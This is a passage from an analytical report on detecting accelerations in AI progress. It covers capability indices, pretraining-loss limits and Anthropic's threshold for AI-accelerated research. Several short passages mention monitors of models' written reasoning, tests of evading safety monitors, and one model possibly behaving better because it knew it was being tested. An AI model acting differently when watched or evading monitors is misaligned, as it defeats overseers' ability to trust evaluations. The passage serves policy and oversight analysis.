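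The separate lines benefited from hindsight that no forecaster could have had in mid-2024. By 2026, Epoch AI knew that reasoning models had mattered, and it drew the dividing line accordingly. Testing on later data protects against curves that fit noise, but not against using hindsight to choose which candidates to test. The "reasoning model" label also covers several changes whose effects the study cannot separate. Over the same few months, developers used more computing power for each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. The study appeared 19 months after OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

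### How a jump turns into a change of pace

A monitor who fits one trend line to a series that contains a jump will mistake the jump for faster progress. Suppose an indicator rises by one point per reading, with an extra six-point jump between the tenth and eleventh readings. A straight line fitted to 20 readings has a slope of 1.45, so progress looks 45% faster than it was before or after the jump. In general, a jump of J points in the middle of n readings adds about 1.5J/n to the slope. The fitted line also makes the jump look like a gradual rise over the whole series.

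A broken line whose two parts must meet has a different fault. It cannot step upwards, so it has to start climbing before the jump in order to reach the new level in time, and the estimated date comes out too early. If the jump is J points and the slopes before and after it are b₁ and b₂, the two trends meet

J / (b₂ − b₁)

before the jump.

The ECI numbers come from a September 2026 update, in which Epoch AI fitted one line to the ten record-setting non-reasoning models and another to the 13 record-setting reasoning models. The first line rises about 6.4 points a year and the second about 14.2. On 12 September 2024, the non-reasoning line was at 132.6 and the reasoning line at 137.3, a jump of 4.7 points, or almost nine months of progress at the old pace. Because the slopes differ by about 7.8 points a year, the lines cross 0.6 years (4.7 / 7.8) earlier, at the beginning of February 2024,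 seven months before any reasoning model was available.

The models released between February and September pull a fitted break towards the later date, and Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 8 April 2024 lies in between. The comparison is only rough, because the earlier analysis used an older version of the index and included models from as far back as 2021. But the same effect probably explains why that analysis's 90% interval for the date of the break ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before the release of the reasoning models that supposedly caused it.

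The interval begins on 17 March 2023 and spans 17 months, so the delay before December 2025 could have been anywhere from 16 to 33 months. The size of the speed-up is similarly uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

Epoch AI's table of scores also suggests that something changed before the reasoning models arrived. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the record rose by only 0.3 points. Over the next 12 months, the record among non-reasoning models alone rose by 11 points, ending with GPT-4.5. A straight line through all the non-reasoning models averages the flat year with the steep one. The first year may look flatter than it was because GPT-4's score, which has an interval of 121 to 130, may be too high. But even if the score were 123, the value on Epoch AI's line, the first year's gain would have been 3.5 points, less than a third of the second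 year's. Non-reasoning models may have benefited early from the same training methods that later produced the reasoning models.

A jump leaves a monitor less time to respond than a change of pace does. If the pace had merely doubled in April 2024, the index would have taken about eight months to rise 4.7 points above the old trend, whereas with a jump the gain was there on the day of release.

Yet the first two scores after the jump did not stand out. For September 2024, Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval around the old trend runs from 127 to 138, and o1-mini and o1-preview scored 136.6 and 135.8. The full version of o1 was the first to score above the interval, with 142.7 in December 2024, when the upper limit was 139. Epoch AI calculated the interval from all ten non-reasoning record models, half of which came out after the jump, so a monitor at the time would have had a different interval.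 Still, if the index had existed then, three months would have been a realistic detection delay. The actual delay was at least a year longer because the index did not exist yet and then because nobody had run the test.

### Accelerations inside one company

Both of Epoch AI's analyses track the best model from any company. In a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that this approach hides what happened at each developer. On this account, the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and OpenAI's models set the frontier because the company pulled ahead of its rivals. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration that year, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, about twofold, at a different time, rather than the frontier speeding up twice.

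Epoch AI's September table lists every model's score, so readers can check this. OpenAI's best score rose by less than 3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and August 2024. It then rose by 7.6 points in five weeks with the release of o1-mini. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it rose by 14 points a year. The date of the change fits nostalgebraist's account, but the change looks more like a large jump than a simple doubling of the pace.

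Anthropic's best score rose by 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 22 points a year, about 80% faster. The later pace depends heavily on the last model, and is only 16 points a year if the series ends with Claude Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days before Fable 5.

This second acceleration did not show up at the frontier, which Epoch AI found had advanced in a straight line since September 2024. Of the 13 reasoning models that set a record, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one, Fable 5, from Anthropic. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5 at release, and even with faster progress, Anthropic needed more than eight months to close that gap. During that time, none of its new models were in the data to which Epoch AI fitted the line. A detector that tracked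 only the frontier could not have detected Anthropic's acceleration, however sensitive it was.

The choice of which earlier models to compare against caused confusion at the time. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* discussed two measures of Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's internal version of the index, the model appeared to represent about six months of progress in two months. On Epoch AI's scale, outsiders estimated its score at about 161, which was on trend. Todd suspected that the two indices weighted programming and mathematics differently. A commenter pointed out that both figures came from the same Anthropic data, converted to Epoch AI's scale for the second. Mythos Preview was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but about where one would expect the industry's best model to be.

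Todd concluded that it was too early to tell. A single model above the trend might be a fluke, or Anthropic might only be catching up, or it might have used an unusually large training run that it could not keep repeating. He proposed waiting to see whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend. This is an informal repeated-measurement rule, and it brought the usual delay. About seven months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the recent pace at roughly twice that of the period up to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. By then, about a year had passed since the change.

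The cause of an acceleration also matters, because it affects what to expect next. Many people attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI models helping to develop their successors. If they are right, the pace should keep rising as models improve. nostalgebraist proposed a less dramatic explanation. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning had doubled OpenAI's pace in 2024, when coding agents were not yet good enough for anyone to credit them. The same method may have reached full scale at Anthropic a year later. If so, the pace should double only once and then hold steady, as OpenAI's did.

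Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic released in February 2025, weakens this explanation. It scored 7.5 points more than the company's best model of four months earlier, while Anthropic's average pace would have brought a little over 4 points in that time. Anthropic may therefore have had a small reasoning jump of its own well before late 2025, and whatever happened later would need another cause. But the interval for the older model's score is 9 points wide, and Anthropic could have greatly increased its training effort after its first reasoning model. Settling the question would require figures on how much computing power Anthropic spent on reinforcement learning, which are not public.

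*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's index in several ways. METR had ruled out a jump on its own as the explanation. Leaving out the smaller Sonnet models, dprkay found that a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fit the data quite well. If the jump is real, a trend line fitted without it will show part of the jump as extra slope, as in the invented example with 20 readings. dprkay guessed that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and had doubled only recently, but warned that the error bars were large enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

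OpenAI later had its own break, in its pretraining loss around March 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) likewise attributes it to delayed work producing results all at once.

### Do the indicators share the same errors?

The three indicators that point to an acceleration in 2024 overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. They measure mostly the same models, and the mathematics index and ECI both draw on Epoch AI's own benchmark results. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers have trained their models heavily. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. WeirdML, the only indicator in the study with a markedly different set-up, is also the only one that shows no acceleration.

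Testing conditions changed along with the models. Reasoning models use far more computing power per answer, and testers usually run them at a high setting. Part of the jump in September 2024 therefore comes from the extra computation per question. That part is a real gain in what the models can do, but it makes it harder to tell whether the underlying training has improved faster.

METR's scale may have exaggerated the acceleration. AI models find its tasks between 2 and 30 minutes about equally hard, so a small gain in ability can move a model's time horizon from one end of that range to the other. Leading models crossed the range in 2024. In the METR figures that Epoch AI used, the time horizon rose from 6 minutes for Claude 3 Opus in February to 30 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, doubling every 107 days. But growth hardly slowed once models passed 30 minutes, as it should have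 if the scale explained all of the acceleration. From o1, at 39 minutes in December 2024, to Claude Opus 4.5, at 289 minutes in November 2025, the horizon doubled every 119 days.

METR's new task suite of January 2026 also added to the apparent speed-up. On the older suite, the time horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, doubling every 187 days. The new suite's lower estimates for GPT-4 and higher estimate for GPT-5 would shorten that doubling time to 148 or 134 days, depending on which of METR's two revised GPT-4 estimates one uses. The new estimates may well be better, but comparing the seven-month doubling time of 2025 with the 131-day one of 2026 means comparing different task suites as well as different periods.

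dprkay raised a more general suspicion, that indices like ECI may have a built-in tendency to form straight lines. People who design benchmarks react to what the latest models can do, and developers train for the benchmarks that people watch. If so, a steady index partly reflects the habits of the people who make the tests, and a break in it may mean that those habits changed. Nobody has tested this idea, and it would not easily explain why the break in METR's series, which rests on tasks of fixed length, came within months of the break in ECI. None of these shared errors seems large enough to remove the acceleration of 2024, but together they make its size less certain than the agreement between the indicators suggests.

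### Large moves on single tests

Scores on individual tests have moved much more abruptly than the indices. One example is ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that when it launched the test in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

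The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that people had been paid to do and measures how often evaluators judge the result to be at least as good as the human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported a best score of 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, listed scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

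Elicitation accounts for part of such differences. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 70.3% to 100% when testers used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models instead of the standard one. The model was the same in both runs, so the set-up alone produced the gain of about 30 points, which is more than three times the gap between Astra and Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up. A monitor who compared an early model on the standard set-up with Astra on the adapted one would have overstated how much the models had improved. However, the standard results alone would not have shown that a model could already solve the whole test.

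Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index at a high effort setting. The 2.5% result from October 2025 came from different agents with different tools, and no published comparison shows how the older models would have done with the newer tools. This makes it harder to tell how much of the gain on this index came from the model.

The other complication is the steep middle of a test's range. In the formula behind ECI, a score P corresponds to a position on the ability scale of

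a(θ − b) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

On this scale, going from 2.5% to 21% is a gain of 2.3 units, and going from 21% to 41.3% is a gain of 1.0. The second gain is slightly larger in percentage points but less than half as large in ability. It also happened much faster, with GPT-6 Astra available by September 2026 and Fable 5.2 following in November. At the rate of the preceding 11 months, a gain of 1.0 would have taken between four and five months instead of about two. This hints at progress faster than the trend, but the evidence is weak because it is a single reading from a different company's model at a high effort setting.

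All-or-nothing scoring steepens the rise further, because the Remote Labor Index gives no credit for a project that falls slightly short of professional quality.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how little two readings can settle. From 1% to 70.3% is a gain of 5.5 units over eight months. If ability had risen by the same amount every month, the scores at two-month intervals would have been:

| Months after launch | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
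|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1% | 4% | 13% | 38% | 70% |

Almost half of the gain in points would have come in the last two months, without any jump. An abrupt change in month seven would have produced the same first and last scores. Only tests of the models released in between, on the same set-up, can distinguish the two cases. The total gain is also uncertain, because the first score was under 1% and the true starting point may have been far lower.

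Over the same period, the general index continued its earlier trend. GPT-6 Astra's ECI score of 166 in September 2026 lies almost exactly on the line Epoch AI had fitted to models released up to June. Anyone who followed only the index would have seen ordinary progress while ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to mostly solved.

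## Is pretraining loss a steadier gauge of progress, and what does it miss?

Testers have to keep replacing benchmarks with harder ones. Pretraining loss stays useful for longer because it measures how well a model predicts ordinary text or code, and developers use it to forecast how strong a model will be. OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December. Both curves are fairly smooth, but OpenAI's loss hardly changed while reasoning models brought one of the largest known jumps in capability.

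### How the loss is calculated

For every position in a text, a language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results over all N tokens:

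loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.4 and "chocolate" 0.05. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.92 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, 2.07. If the probability of "chocolate" doubles, the loss falls to 1.84. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 2.07 gives a perplexity of about 8, so the model predicts as well as someone guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

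Pretraining loss is steady because it averages over many tokens. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, the average over a million independent tokens has a standard error of 0.0015. By comparison, a success rate of 50% on 230 tasks has a standard error of more than three percentage points. Tokens from the same file resemble one another, so the true error of the loss is larger, but much of it cancels when testers compare models on the same text.

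Training data can still distort comparisons of loss, because a model predicts text better if it has trained on similar text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, could not use loss to compare small models trained on different collections of text. They used benchmarks instead, which made their results noisier, so they trained with several random seeds.

### OpenAI's figures and proposal

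In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in prediction is the key thing to track because most AI methods harness the intelligence that comes from training one large predictor. OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training data.

The table gives some of the results. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 values come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology news outlet. The last column shows scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic published in its reply.

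| Model | Released | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model | Unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. That probability is 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra and would be 50% at a loss of 0.69. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. A model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and nobody had predicted that from the loss. Some abilities stay at chance until the loss falls below a critical value, so they can improve suddenly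 even when the loss curve is smooth.

The proposed common limits follow from this uncertainty. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki's example of a milestone that developers would have to reach before crossing the first limit is a successor to the current monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI employees stressed afterwards that this was not yet a specific proposal.

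Pachocki also concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare, that the loss is not tied to tests of specific abilities, that it leaves out advances made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list these four weaknesses in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

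### Nine months from the break to its discovery

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR put the speed-up at between four and ten times.

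METR published this fit on 24 November, two days after OpenAI released the data and nine months after the estimated break. Outsiders spent nearly all of those nine months waiting for the data release, which a better statistical method could not have sped up.

Inside OpenAI, the delay depended on noise. After the break, the gap between the old and new trends grew by about 0.011 a month, but single models can differ by more than twice that for other reasons. For example, GPT-4.5's loss was 0.026 lower than o3's, although the two came out within two months of each other. If models typically lie 0.015 from the trend, the gap would reach three times that after four months, in June 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. So when GPT-5.5 came out in April, the loss had not clearly passed a level OpenAI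 had reached 14 months earlier.

OpenAI could have started counting sooner than the release dates on METR's chart suggest, because a developer can measure the loss as soon as pretraining ends. In August 2026, for example, an internal Anthropic model had a loss of 0.238, while Claude Fable 5.1, released that month, had 0.248. A fall of that size takes about six months at Anthropic's average pace since 2023.

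机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as falling much more steeply in 2026, but the released models it lists up to Claude Opus 5.5 show no such change. Their loss fell from 0.250 in April to 0.243 in September, or 0.017 a year, which is slightly slower than the average since Claude 1 in March 2023. Someone who saw only those models would have had no reason to suspect a change. The internal models' loss fell clearly faster, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, or about 0.05 a year.

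### Catch-up, tokenizers and a small test set

The bend in OpenAI's curve could reflect a one-time catch-up rather than a lasting change of pace. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the research it already had, and then trained several larger models with unused computing power.

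OpenAI's figures fit this explanation quite well. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or at least 0.06 a year, and then by only 0.008 in the two years to o3. That flat stretch is as unusual as the steep one that followed. A line fitted through a few catch-up steps makes the pace look faster, just as a line fitted through a jump does. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year, about a quarter of METR's recent figure.

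When OpenAI would reach the window Pachocki describes depends heavily on the assumed pace. The table starts from the internal model, at 0.732 in November 2026.

| Assumed pace | Fall per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's line before the break | 0.022 | 17 months | 28 months |
| Average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.041 | 9 months | 15 months |
| METR's line after the break | 0.156 | 2.5 months | 4 months |

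Another six months of data should separate the last two cases. By then the loss would have fallen by 0.02 at the average pace and by 0.08 at the recent one, a difference about four times the assumed scatter between models. Until then, a developer who has to set a date for new safeguards can't safely assume the slower pace.

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can also distort the loss. Suppose the losses on all the tokens in a file add up to 240. The loss per token is 0.80 if the tokenizer splits the file into 300 tokens and 0.96 if it splits it into 250 longer ones, even though the model has predicted the file equally well in both cases.

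OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, so it usually needs fewer tokens for a given text. Without a correction, GPT-4o's loss would look too high, hiding some of the progress since GPT-4 and making the early part of the curve too flat. That could exaggerate the bend, but it could not cause the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

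The problem is larger between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would be much closer to a common limit on loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Random error is an unlikely cause, since OpenAI tested every model on the same code and any oddities in the sample would affect them all similarly.

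Ord's stronger objection is that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested openly available models on code, web pages and other text, and found that the choice of text made little difference to how well loss predicted capability. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not settle the question for OpenAI's own models. OpenAI could settle it by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

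### Capability gains that leave the loss unchanged

Kaplan objects to a limit based on loss mainly because it misses reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their AECI scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost the same loss, with scores of 130, 133 and 140.

The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 therefore left almost no trace in OpenAI's pretraining loss. A cumulative sum or any other detector applied to that series would have raised no alarm, however low its threshold, because nothing in the series had changed. An indicator can stay flat because capability is steady or because it doesn't measure the part that changed, and its readings alone aren't enough to tell which. A monitor needs a second indicator that covers what happens after pretraining.

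Conversely, OpenAI's AECI score rose more slowly during the period that contains the steep fall in loss. It rose by 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3 (24 points a year), while the loss did not change, and by 27 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra (17 points a year), while the loss fell by 0.141. METR likewise found that ECI had not sped up as much as the loss in 2026, according to 机器之心.

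A limit on loss could also block a less capable model while allowing a more capable one. If developers had agreed in 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.89, they could not have trained GPT-4.5, which scored 137, but could have trained o3, which scored 149. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

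Ivanov estimated how much progress pretraining loss misses, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A formula predicting a model's ECI score from its loss and release date fitted the data well. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress (95% interval: 35% to 75%) came without any fall in loss.

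If the same holds for leading companies, capping the loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Even that may well overstate the slowdown, because developers under a cap would put more of their effort into everything besides pretraining than the developers Ivanov studied, who were free to improve pretraining too.

### What happens when the loss becomes a limit

Kaplan also expects developers to distort the loss once it is used to restrict them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people treat it as a target. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a company can make it look worse and lose almost nothing. 机器之心 lists several ways to do this without necessarily weakening the finished model, such as changing how training winds down or adding other training goals alongside prediction. Making a model look worse on ECI is harder, because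 the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be highly capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to some correct tokens. A less obvious change, giving a probability of one in a billion to one correct token in a hundred, would raise a model's loss by about 0.2. That would be enough to make OpenAI's internal model look weaker than GPT-4.

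Auditors could catch such tricks by reading the training code, or by briefly training the model further, a form of elicitation, to see whether its loss drops sharply. The right response is less clear if a company switches to a training method that does not predict one token at a time, since it may have good reasons for the change. In a reply to Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman calls the loss very easy to game. Davidmanheim thinks most plausible alternatives would be even easier to game.

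Kaplan's remaining objection is about safety. If pretraining were capped, companies would probably train smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated audit of four models that had gone through later training together, scores for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) fell steadily as model size increased, from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

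This is weak evidence that larger pretrained models are safer. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. As Kaplan acknowledges, stronger pretrained models can also do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures. Faisal lists three: a capability score taken after all training, such as ECI; direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors; and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures for unreleased models. They could also remove much of the publication delay if they are allowed to report what they find.

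### Progress that builds up behind a limit

A limit on pretraining loss can hide progress even when it is honestly applied and well measured. A company barred from training a model below a certain loss can still look for better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the progress it makes but can't yet use an overhang. If the company later breaks the limit, or the other companies agree to relax it, it can apply all those methods in one training run. A rival can do the same with stolen methods.

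If methods improved for a year at the pace METR measured after February 2026, the next unrestricted model could have a loss 0.156 lower than the last, a slightly larger drop than the whole fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Until then, the reported loss would stay at the limit. A limit on training holds the models back, whereas a rate cap on an indicator misreports a capability that already exists, but both leave whoever is monitoring equally unprepared for the jump.

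A monitor could look for this hidden progress in small experiments. Patel and Han trained small models with the published data and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Evaluators with access to a company's latest methods could repeat such a test every few months, without anyone training a model beyond the limit.

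Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI development. Their main reason is that the limit would gain time, and an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs that gain. The overhang might also never be released all at once, because companies could lift the limit gradually or keep it.

They expect that outsiders would notice the worst cases of gaming and that companies could then tighten the standard. They accept that later training alone might produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. In their view, this makes the limit incomplete but not harmful, as long as it does not crowd out other measures. They want an independent body to judge compliance, which Pachocki's proposal does not specify. They would support the limit much more strongly if it also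 restricted research into better pretraining methods.

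## How did Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research deal with uncertain readings?

One of the measures Kaplan would combine with pretraining loss is how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic already had a threshold for this speed-up, and on 10 November 2026 it stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models. Measurements of its existing models put the speed-up close to the threshold but were too imprecise to show whether it was above or below.

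### What the threshold requires

The threshold is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

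- Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve at double the earlier pace. It has to beat two earlier paces: the one it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest "extended" one it has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
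- Continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the old pace. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

The July revision settled a case that had come up in discussion, in which a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI made up the loss. Progress would then be twice as fast as without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because such a trend might continue without accelerating. The threshold is meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever better successors. But the two effects cancel out in the indicator,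 so if the shortage ended, the pace could double without any earlier warning.

Anthropic had already revised the threshold in April, and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### "Extended", "expect" and "plausible"

The word "extended" applies only to the old pace. Anthropic requires that pace to cover at least three generations, which prevents one model's lucky score from raising the threshold. But choosing the fastest of several stretches still raises it somewhat. Suppose the true old pace was 14 points a year, and Anthropic measured it over three separate stretches with a typical error of 2 points a year. The fastest of the three would average 15.7 points a year, so a true doubling to 28 would look like a 1.8-fold speed-up.

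The new pace does not have to last for three generations, and because the threshold uses the word "expect", Anthropic doesn't have to wait until it can measure a doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research that produced the tested models is over. A forecast can eliminate the detection delay or even give advance warning, but it may be wrong, and others can check it only if they know what it predicted.

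The word "plausible" sets a low standard of proof that AI caused a speed-up. Staff, computing power and AI use tend to grow together, so proving the cause could take much longer than measuring the speed-up. The lower standard avoids that delay but makes false alarms more likely. The third condition is stricter because further acceleration must seem likely, not just plausible. Anthropic itself decides whether the conditions are met.

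### How slowly a fitted slope responds

Earlier versions of the policy set fixed testing intervals, but the current one does not specify how to measure the pace. A common method would be to fit a straight line through the last two years of readings and track its slope. The line's value at the latest reading reacts quickly to a jump, but its slope reacts slowly when the pace increases, because most of the readings still come from the slower period.

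If the pace doubles and a fraction u of the window has passed since then, the estimated ratio of the new pace to the old is

1 + 3u² − 2u³

To see why, let the window have length 1 and the old pace be 1. A reading taken a time s after the change lies s above the old trend. Least squares weights each excess by the reading's distance from the middle of the window, which is s + ½ − u, and divides the total by 1/12, the value the same sum has for a line of slope 1. The extra slope is therefore

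12 ∫₀ᵘ s(s + ½ − u) ds = 3u² − 2u³

| Time since the pace doubled | Estimated ratio, two-year window | Estimated ratio, one-year window |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.04 | 1.16 |
| 6 months | 1.16 | 1.50 |
| 9 months | 1.32 | 1.84 |
| 12 months | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 18 months | 1.84 | 2.00 |
| 24 months | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The formula assumes evenly spaced readings, no noise, a sudden change and an accurately known old pace. The slope rises sooner if a developer releases models more often after the speed-up. A larger speed-up also reaches the threshold earlier. With a two-year window, the estimate passes 2 after about 15 months if the pace has risen 2.5-fold, and after a year if it has tripled. An exact doubling takes the longest, because the estimate reaches 2 only when all the old readings have left the window. Even then, noise would put about half of all estimates below 2.

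METR avoided this lag in its assessment of Anthropic by splitting the readings at October 2025 and comparing the pace before and after. Neither slope mixes old and new readings, so without noise the ratio would be right from the second reading onwards. But with noise, a slope fitted to a few readings is very uncertain. In an invented example, an indicator has eight readings a year, a typical error of 2 points, and a pace that doubles from 14 to 28 points a year. Six months after the change, the two-year window gives a ratio of 1.16, give or take 0.06. The split gives 2, give or take 0.5, even if the old pace is known exactly. The window therefore misses most of the increase despite its small error, and the split's estimate, though right on average, is too uncertain to act on with confidence. After a year, the typical error of the split estimate falls to about 0.18.

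The split also needs a date, which a monitor can only guess at while the change is happening.

### From "less than 2" to a determination

In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report drew on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its size, wording and coarse questions. The report also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

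The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, covered models as of 15 July, including an internal model called Model 2, which anyone tracking only released models would have missed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2 appeared to be stronger than Mythos, Anthropic's most capable released line, and that the company did not plan to release it.

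In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it remained below the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was more equivocal, with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it concluded that the speed-up was below 2, but added that the overall figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

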